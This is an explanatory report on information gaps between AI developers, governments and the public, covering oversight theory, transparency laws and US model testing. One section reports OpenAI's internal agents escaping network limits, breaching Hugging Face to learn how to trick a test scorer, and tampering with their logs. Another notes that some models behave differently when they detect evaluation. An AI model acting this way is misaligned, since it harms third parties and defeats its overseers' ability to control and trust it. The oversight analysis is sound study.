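# Information asymmetry between AI developers, states and the public as an oversight problem

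## What is information asymmetry in AI oversight?

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. The seller of a used car, for instance, usually knows more about the engine than the buyer. In artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that build the most capable systems know more about them than the governments that regulate and buy them, and both know more than the public. Oversight means checking what a powerful party does and correcting it when it goes wrong, which is hard when the overseer knows less than the party it oversees.

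*Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (Howell, 2024) starts from the familiar complaint that regulated firms know far more than their regulators, but adds that AI developers are themselves still learning what their systems can do.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can lose that status within a year or two, without changing, as more capable models appear. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody, including the developer, can list in advance everything people might do with it.

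Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it. Staff may have a model writing code or running experiments long before outsiders can try it, but its use can still affect outsiders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests between May and July 2026. The agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

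An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Whoever has them can study the model closely and alter it, and the developer cannot take them back. With a closed model, users send questions to the developer's computers and see only the answers.

### Principals and agents

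Economists and political scientists usually analyse such gaps as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it for the principal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 definition of this relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. When the two have different interests or information, the relationship creates "agency costs". These are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because some of the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

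*Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins's article on how the US Congress controls federal agencies, gives three conditions for delegation to cause losses: the agent can act without prior consent, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective check on what it does. An agent that shares the principal's aims does little harm even when the principal isn't monitoring it.

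In a democracy these relations form a chain. Voters delegate to elected representatives, legislatures delegate to executive agencies, and the agencies rely on developers, who build the systems, test them and report the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe these relationships as nested, and point out that at every link the people deciding may know more than those who depend on them and may have stronger incentives to proceed than to pause. Ignorance compounds along the chain, because voters who judge a government's handling of AI are judging officials who are themselves judging a company's account of its own work.

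The relationship between governments and developers fits the theory only loosely. No government hired the AI companies to build frontier models the way shareholders hire a manager, and a company that trains a model with investors' money works for those investors first. But governments leave developers much of the job of finding out whether the systems are safe, and in that job the developer is recognisably their agent. McCubbins's conditions are present there too. A company can often train and use a model before any official has agreed to it, it may profit from speed, and officials may be unable to tell whether its tests were any good.

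Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses insurance to illustrate the two standard problems that follow. Moral hazard is bad conduct after the bargain, as when an insured driver grows reckless. Adverse selection arises from what the principal could not see beforehand, as when smokers sign up for health insurance. A developer that promises thorough tests and then cuts them short is a case of moral hazard, while a ministry that picks an AI supplier without knowing which one has weak security faces adverse selection. (Some recent work, such as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), uses the same terms with the AI system itself as the agent. Here the agent is the company.)

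A regulator's lack of information also limits the tools it can use. A Pigouvian tax, a common remedy for harmful side effects, charges a firm for the damage it does to others. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) find in an economic model that such a tax does not achieve the best outcome, because beliefs about the risks differ and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial results to decide between release and withdrawal.

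### Facts and findings

Complaints about information asymmetry often confuse two gaps that need different remedies. The first is a gap in facts, because the developer holds test logs, incident reports and internal messages that outsiders do not have. The second is a gap in analysis, because a party with every relevant document may still lack the people, time or tools to draw findings from them. Disclosure closes the gap in facts but does not by itself narrow the gap in analysis, which a company may even widen by handing over a hundred thousand unsorted pages.

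McCubbins makes a similar point about Congress. Legislators have plenty of sources outside the agencies, including their staff, interest groups and private citizens, but they struggle to assess whether the information is accurate. McCubbins adds that they need to know only enough to infer, with some accuracy, whether an agency is serving their interests, which doesn't require mastering the technical detail. That standard is encouraging, but it is far from obvious how much overseers would need to know about a frontier model to meet it.

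Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and argues that the kind of obstacle to oversight changes as systems become more capable relative to their overseers. The simplest case is COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts about as well as untrained volunteers do. Trade secrecy prevents outsiders from checking it, and forced disclosure could remove that obstacle. Some frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, and Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A single analyst rated the six cases, and Rost concedes that the ratings cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions. Even without the ratings, the distinction between trade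 secrecy and opacity that disclosure cannot remove seems sound.

The gap in analysis also occurs inside companies. In the OpenAI incident, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit about two months later, in July.

Proposals for outside scrutiny have to address both gaps. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper on large language models (AI models that work mainly with text), lists six requirements for effective scrutiny. Access addresses the gap in facts, and resources and expertise address the gap in analysis. The other three, a searching attitude, independence and proportionality to the risks, concern how reviewers do their work.

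### The four stages of oversight

Oversight has four stages: obtaining evidence, analysing it, verifying the finding, and making the responsible body answer for it. A hypothetical case shows how oversight can fail at each stage.

Suppose a company called Tarn releases a model and announces that the model gave no useful help in any of 462 valid trials in which testers posed as people trying to make a biological weapon. The statement is misleading to the point of being false, because Tarn ran 500 trials and excluded the 38 in which the model did help, calling them "formatting errors".

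*Obtaining evidence.* The logs are on Tarn's servers, and the public has only a one-page summary. A reader might wonder about the odd number 462 but can't check it until a regulator demands the logs, an auditor sees them under contract or an employee leaks them. In real cases, outsiders have sometimes had less than a summary. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, the document in which a developer reports such results.

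People who obtain information must also be able to analyse it. An employee sends a journalist everything, including 500 long conversations full of microbiology, mixed in with thousands of files from other tests in which "formatting error" did refer to a formatting error. The journalist has the facts, but somebody must still compare the discarded trials with the retained ones, and must know enough biology to see that the discarded answers were useful. A strong AI model might do the sorting quickly if its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can do with a released model) allow it to read about pathogens.

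A pattern in leaked files could have an innocent explanation. The files may be forged or incomplete, the 38 trials may really have been faulty, or the AI model that did the sorting may have made mistakes. The journalist has to establish where the files came from, ask a second expert to judge the answers without knowing which trials Tarn discarded, and ask the company to respond to the result. Repeating the trials would help, but the results might differ because Tarn has since changed the model or because its testers used a version without the public filters.

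The journalist publishes the story, and Tarn calls it misleading. The journalist cannot hold Tarn to account by forcing it to open its servers or withdraw the model. A regulator, court or legislature may be able to, if the law gives it the power and it decides to act. If none of them does, Tarn carries on even though the public knows the truth.

The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose account of accountability Rost adopts, sets similar conditions. Observers must be able to see the agent's conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Bovens does not list analysis and verification as a separate condition, though they make up most of the work in the Tarn case.

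### Police patrols and fire alarms

Officials can do this work themselves or leave much of it to others. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named these two methods "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, and the terms are still in use. In police patrol oversight, officials look for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field visits and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch on their behalf, and they act when someone complains. A government institute that routinely tests new frontier models is conducting police patrol oversight, while a law that protects employees who report false safety claims sets up fire alarm oversight.

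The 1984 article argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight of the agencies because it had sensibly chosen to rely on fire alarms. These take little of legislators' time, a complaint proves that some constituent cares, and the legislator who fixes the problem can claim the credit. McCubbins later reported that fire alarms are the most common form of congressional oversight. Magazinnik counters with a criticism by the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies can use such procedures to constrain themselves in ways that suit them, rather than simply submitting to them. A developer that designs its own safety tests can similarly choose constraints that suit it.

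Alarms also depend on procedures that let outsiders learn what is planned and object to it. In the United States, many of these procedures come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires federal agencies to announce that they are considering a rule, invite comments, and deal explicitly with the evidence they receive. The Act binds agencies, so it does not oblige a private company to invite comments before it trains a model. Some wrongs also leave nobody with an obvious reason to complain. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it at once, whereas Tarn's false claim does no visible harm until someone misuses the model.

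People who raise an alarm may be wrong or lying. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, observe that a legislator can learn about hidden conduct by monitoring it directly, from the agent's own report, or from an informed third party. Monitoring takes substantial resources, agents may keep quiet about what they know, and third parties have their own interests. In their formal model, a legislator chooses between a proposal and the existing policy, each represented by a point on a line from 0 to 1. The legislator values an outcome X at −|X − P|, where P is the legislator's ideal point, and so prefers whichever policy is closer to P. An informant with a different ideal point may know where the proposal lies when the legislator does not.

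Suppose the existing policy lies at 0.3, the legislator's ideal is 0.5, and a proposal lies at either 0.6, which the legislator would accept, or 0.9, which the legislator would reject. An informant whose ideal is 0.9 wants the proposal to pass in both cases and will report 0.6 in both, so the report carries no information. The legislator can learn from the report if the legislator knows that the informant wants much the same thing, or if the penalty for lying exceeds the gain from the lie, which here is 0.6, the distance from 0.3 to 0.9. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that oversight depends on whether legislators can shape their informants' motives. Legislators who cannot learn enough to tell good conduct from bad give up control when they delegate.

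Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, apply the argument to elections, where voters are the principals and politicians the agents. They warn of biased "sentinels", who report only the errors that hurt them, much as students complain about grades that are too low but not ones that are too high. If a sentinel raises the alarm too often, people learn to ignore it. Their main caveat is that voters must be able to verify an alarm with almost no effort, since otherwise the accused can dismiss it as fake. They therefore emphasize trusted media and investigative journalism.

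The parties to AI oversight differ in their ability to warn of a problem or respond to one. Developers hold most of the facts and often the strongest tools, including unreleased models. Executive agencies, from regulators to the military and intelligence services, can sometimes compel evidence, and some are customers of the developers. Legislatures define the agencies' powers and can question both agencies and developers in public. Auditors see nonpublic material, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a supervisor may come to depend on the company it supervises for access and expertise, while outsiders struggle to judge the supervisor.

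Journalists cannot compel disclosure, and rely on sources and publication. Open-source investigators use material anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, permits and company records, so they can establish only facts that leave a trace outside the company. Citizens can vote, but Cameron and Gordon note that informed voters provide a public good on which uninformed voters can free-ride, so few have much reason to study the logs. Foreign governments can regulate products sold in their own markets. People in other countries may bear a model's risks without having delegated anything to its developer or to the government that oversees it.

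Fire-alarm oversight therefore needs outsiders who can recognise a problem and prove it to others. If developers and some state agencies analyse evidence with AI models that journalists and citizens cannot use, more disclosure may not be enough. Some would infer that the public must have strong models too, since people who cannot test an official account will struggle to contest it. By McCubbins's more modest standard, a competent auditor or a regulator with the power to demand documents might learn enough on the public's behalf, without the dangers of giving everyone the same capabilities. Whether democratic oversight of AI requires public access to strong models is an open question, and the answer depends largely on which stage of oversight fails and whether a better model would fix it.

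## What do AI developers know that outsiders do not?

Developers know more than outsiders about at least six subjects: what went into a model, what unreleased models can do, how safety tests turned out, what has gone wrong, how staff use the models, and how customers use them. The best measure of how much developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile each year. ("Foundation model" is a broader term than "frontier model" and includes general-purpose models that were never among the most capable.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies against 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

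The earlier score of 58 is not directly comparable with the later, lower one, because the team rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but none of these in 2025. The total is also a coarse measure, since a company gets as many points for publishing its terms of use as for naming the outsiders who tested its model. The team found AI agents helpful in searching for disclosures but still manually reviewed everything the agents retrieved.

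### Six kinds of facts

Wan and colleagues found that training data and computing power are among the subjects companies are most secretive about. AI labs used to announce the computing power and design of a large model when they released it. Mulani and Whittlestone recount in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Open weights do not solve this problem, because people can download a model and still not know what its developer trained it on. The influential open-weight developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 on Wan and colleagues' transparency index.

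Outsiders usually learn what an unreleased model can do when its developer chooses to tell them. Some companies have made narrow promises to warn governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to notify a US government body if a model needs more than the second level of protection on Anthropic's own scale. Google DeepMind wrote only that it "aims to share information" with governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated risk. Neither company promises in these passages to tell the public.

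Developers publish more about safety tests, but often too little for anyone to repeat them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a model scored well because it had already seen the questions. Developers themselves may not know what their results show. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published biological tests of its model o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", or whether OpenAI knew. Published results also go out of date when a model is updated. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with so little explanation that outside developers started calling the new version Claude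 3.6.

Security incidents and internal deployment are harder to score because outsiders cannot count incidents or deployments they don't know about. The index covers whether a company discloses major security incidents and how it divides computing power among its teams. None of the 100 indicators covers what AI agents may do on the developer's own network or how often they exceed their permissions, which was a serious omission by 2026.

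A company that runs a closed model can also record what customers ask the model and how it answers. The index checks whether developers disclose usage totals, breakdowns by purpose and country, and the five largest government contracts, and usage was another of the subjects on which they disclosed least. The developer of an open-weight model knows much less about how it is used, because other people run copies on their own machines.

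### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how facts about an unreleased model reach the public. A research model that OpenAI had never released mainly carried out the attack, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

For about a week, Hugging Face knew more about the attack than OpenAI, which had developed the agents responsible. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face stopped it with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, and told the public on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July staff found evidence that their own agents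 were to blame.

OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July in a statement that described "an even more capable pre-release model" and said that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill (OpenAI, 2026). On 28 July it explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and named Artifactory as the third-party software whose unknown flaw had let the agents reach the internet. Outsiders wanted much more information, and Fortune (2026) mentions a 13-point list of questions from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Hugging Face published its own technical account, including code, on 29 July. On 5 August OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and that the activity leading to the breach had begun in May.

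The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt and two other investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages.

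Their findings contradicted OpenAI's explanation from July. The agents could already produce the test answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had also tampered with the logs of their actions. Without the transcripts, probably no one could have established the motive, however good their AI tools.

OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the public has little beyond OpenAI's own account of the two months of earlier activity. OpenAI's report also left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. In September, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that the company had kept quiet about a second incident.

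A coalition of 15 states then demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News's *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Until the subpoena, OpenAI had largely decided for itself which of its records outsiders would see.

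### Harmful information management

Companies in older industries did more than keep quiet about risks. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to distinguish four types of practice: influencing what research is done and how (information generation), controlling who sees the results (visibility), influencing how far people trust the evidence (perceived credibility), and avoiding recognition of the risk (acknowledgment). Each type can be compared with a documented case in AI, though some cases fit better than others.

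Tobacco companies influenced what evidence was produced by funding research through their own council, much of it into causes of disease other than smoking. OpenAI's one-week limit on the METR and Redwood inquiry is a mild example of the same influence. The company decided which question outsiders could study, but it also gave them raw transcripts it could have withheld, and METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

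It is easier to show that a company controlled what outsiders could see. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle US government charges that it had withheld information about the health risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. OpenAI's weeks of silence about the German forum also kept information from outsiders, although nobody has shown that the silence broke a reporting duty.

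The drug company Wyeth made its claims seem more credible by paying a contractor to draft journal articles on hormone therapy, which academics then signed. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares tobacco and technology companies' funding of research, cites a Reuters story, based on internal documents, that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. The Google case is fairly similar but much less serious, because Google was editing its own employees' work and readers could see who employed them.

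The case for the fourth type is weaker. Tobacco lawyers ran seminars on "caution in writing", according to *INDRA* (2026), which describes an AI tool for searching industry archives. If employees never write down that a product is dangerous, a court has no written record of that knowledge to find. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the public evidence points to poor monitoring rather than a deliberate effort not to notice them.

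Much of the evidence about the tobacco companies' motives comes from internal documents that lawsuits forced them to release decades later. No such archive exists for AI, so it is too early to say how closely AI developers resemble them. California's suit might produce one, but its size would make it hard to read. A single search in *INDRA* for the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a training programme for the industry's spokespeople, returns 2,936 documents containing about 66 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

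### What the law compels

Three sets of rules require some disclosure, or soon will require it. California's SB 53 places its heaviest requirements on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act largely copies it. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
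|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Much the same | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What officials receive | Incident reports within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Full safety documents, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, to the EU's AI Office |
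| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Confidential summaries, as in California | Risk assessment starts during development, but the duties attach to models on the EU market |

The public reports describe the product more than the company behind it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists their contents as the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, to which large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. The reports cover intended uses but not the actual uses shown in the company's logs. A report is due when a developer deploys a model, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one.

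California relies on confidential reports to oversee how developers use their own models internally. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. They are exempt from the state's public records law, as are incident reports and employees' reports, CalMatters notes in its summary of the bill. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Elected representatives can therefore learn about incidents that are never made public.

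The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap in incident reporting. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency services official, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The attack seems closer to another type of incident the law covers, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their finding that the agents had doctored their logs. It is unclear whether that finding would have changed the state's answer, but the office had to apply the test before the relevant facts were public.

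OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should not have vetoed a broader earlier bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Enforcement is the other weak point. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) more hopefully treats the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but agrees that the state needs stronger means of assessing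 what companies tell it.

Published promises help outsiders even when they have no access to a company's files. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model that crossed its "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity without the safeguards its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). In September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Both complaints are fire alarms in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. To raise the second, the group only needed to check whether OpenAI had published what it had publicly committed to publish.

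None of these state laws is entirely secure, because a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### Leaks and whistleblowers

When developers have no duty to disclose a fact, outsiders may depend on an employee who is willing to reveal it. OpenAI faced a backlash in May 2024 for pressing departing staff to sign broad agreements that restricted what they could say about the company. Lawfare cites this episode as a reason for the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

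Those protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. These employees may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. The provisions do not protect an employee who takes documents to a newspaper, or an engineer on another team who reports strange network traffic.

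Leaks are also incomplete, because people can reveal only what they have seen. One employee could hardly have reconstructed what 1,200 agents did. A tip is most useful when someone with legal powers can use it to identify which records to demand.

### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers defend secrecy on grounds of trade secrets, security and misuse. How strong each defence is depends on the fact in question.

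The trade-secret argument is strongest for training data, but companies take it too far. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a separate law on training data, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A company's exact mixture of data and its cleaning methods could well help a rival, but the names of its main sources would help much less. Twenty of the index's indicators concern training data, so IBM must have disclosed most of them to score 95, though it has less to lose because it isn't competing at the frontier. Developers less often mention another motive for secrecy, which is that a list of sources would help people suing them for copyright infringement. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

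A developer's total computing power gives rivals some idea of its scale and spending. That is a reason to withhold the figure from competitors, but hardly from a government trying to forecast AI development. The same applies to the capabilities of unreleased models. Announcing them might spur rivals or attract thieves, whereas reporting them confidentially to officials is less risky, the main danger being a leak. Mulani and Whittlestone think a small government unit with strong security could keep leaks unlikely, though they still want governments to take the risk seriously. They warn that even the voluntary scheme they propose might discourage companies from running tests that could reveal a risk, and suggest that assurances about liability may be worthwhile.

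The risk of misuse justifies withholding the dangerous answers a model gives in safety tests, but not figures such as the number of trials. The fictional company Tarn could have disclosed that it ran 500 trials and discarded 38 without revealing any biological information.

Security is a good reason to delay news of an incident while a flaw remains open, but it rarely justifies withholding the news permanently. OpenAI withheld Artifactory's name on 21 July, while it was working with the vendor on a fix, and published it a week later. Developers could also report how often internally deployed agents exceeded their permissions without helping an attacker, although a map of which agents can reach which systems would help one.

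Customer records are the only case where the best reason for secrecy is to protect users rather than the developer. Users have a strong claim to keep their conversations private, but that claim does not cover aggregate figures, such as how many people use a model for medical advice or which government departments are its largest customers.

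## What do governments learn about AI models, and what do they publish?

Governments can learn some of what developers keep secret by testing models themselves, but this helps the public only if officials publish what they find. The US federal government tests frontier models that developers provide voluntarily. Since June 2026 it has kept the test rules and most of its findings private. Britain's testers also depend on developers' cooperation but publish far more.

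The US office that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian body in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the department deleted its web page about the agreements. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported no explanation for the deletion. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials.

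Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross asking the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that published findings help American researchers and companies, for example by warning businesses about security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models.

The ban was not total, and officials were evidently still willing to publish some unfavorable findings about a foreign competitor. In July CAISI and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cites that assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary and complains that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

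The secrecy began before June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that earlier agreements gave the government access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but included no provision for telling the public about the tests.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure for examining new models before release.

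The procedure starts with a classified set of tests that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are covered. This part of the order does not address biological weapons or loss of control, so a model that is dangerous in those ways might not be covered.

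A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although press reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 31 March, the government could start testing it on 1 March. The public might wait until May or later, because the order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and everyone else's.

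While officials have the model, they must follow rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to help defenders of critical infrastructure fix weaknesses before attackers find them. The order creates no licence or permit, and it expressly rules out using this procedure to require one.

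The tests and the threshold are classified, so the public knows that a category of covered models exists but not how a model gets into it. The NSA shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order doesn't set criteria for choosing trusted partners or require anyone to name them. It also leaves the nondisclosure terms to a separate "voluntary framework", which it doesn't classify or require anyone to publish.

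The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts cannot catch mistakes.

### June and July 2026

The government restricted two companies' models before the new procedure existed. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then cut off all its customers, because obeying the directive while still serving Americans would have been very awkward.

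*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives two reasons for the directive: a general concern about technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that adversaries might have exploited. Outsiders cannot judge from either reason how serious the flaw was.

The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit, partly because in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

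About two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The US government had never made such a request before a launch. An unnamed source said that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. On the same day, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited number of trusted users, citing "significant progress" in addressing the risks.

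By 27 June Fable 5 had been offline for 15 days, and Axios' *Scoop* reported that the government could lift the limits on it within a week if the Pentagon and the NSA agreed. The administration later lifted them. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. A second Axios *Scoop* reported that CAISI had done more testing in the meantime and that OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions.

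Both companies criticized how the government had handled the releases. Anthropic said the restrictions on its models had not been transparent, fair or based on technical facts, and it wanted Congress to set out a review process in law. OpenAI said government control of access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners.

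The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the release procedure is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" for GPT-5.6 and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

The official's reply may be formally correct about OpenAI, which agreed to a request, but it doesn't describe what happened to Anthropic, which received a binding directive. It is harder to establish whether fear made OpenAI agree. The same Axios source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, which counts somewhat against the critics' explanation. But by late June, the directive was surely one of OpenAI's reasons to comply.

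It is also unclear how much the tests mattered. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its findings had little influence. The article attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. If so, publishing the assessment would have shown the public whether the evidence supported the directive.

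### The framework since August

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and then declined to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. A White House official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

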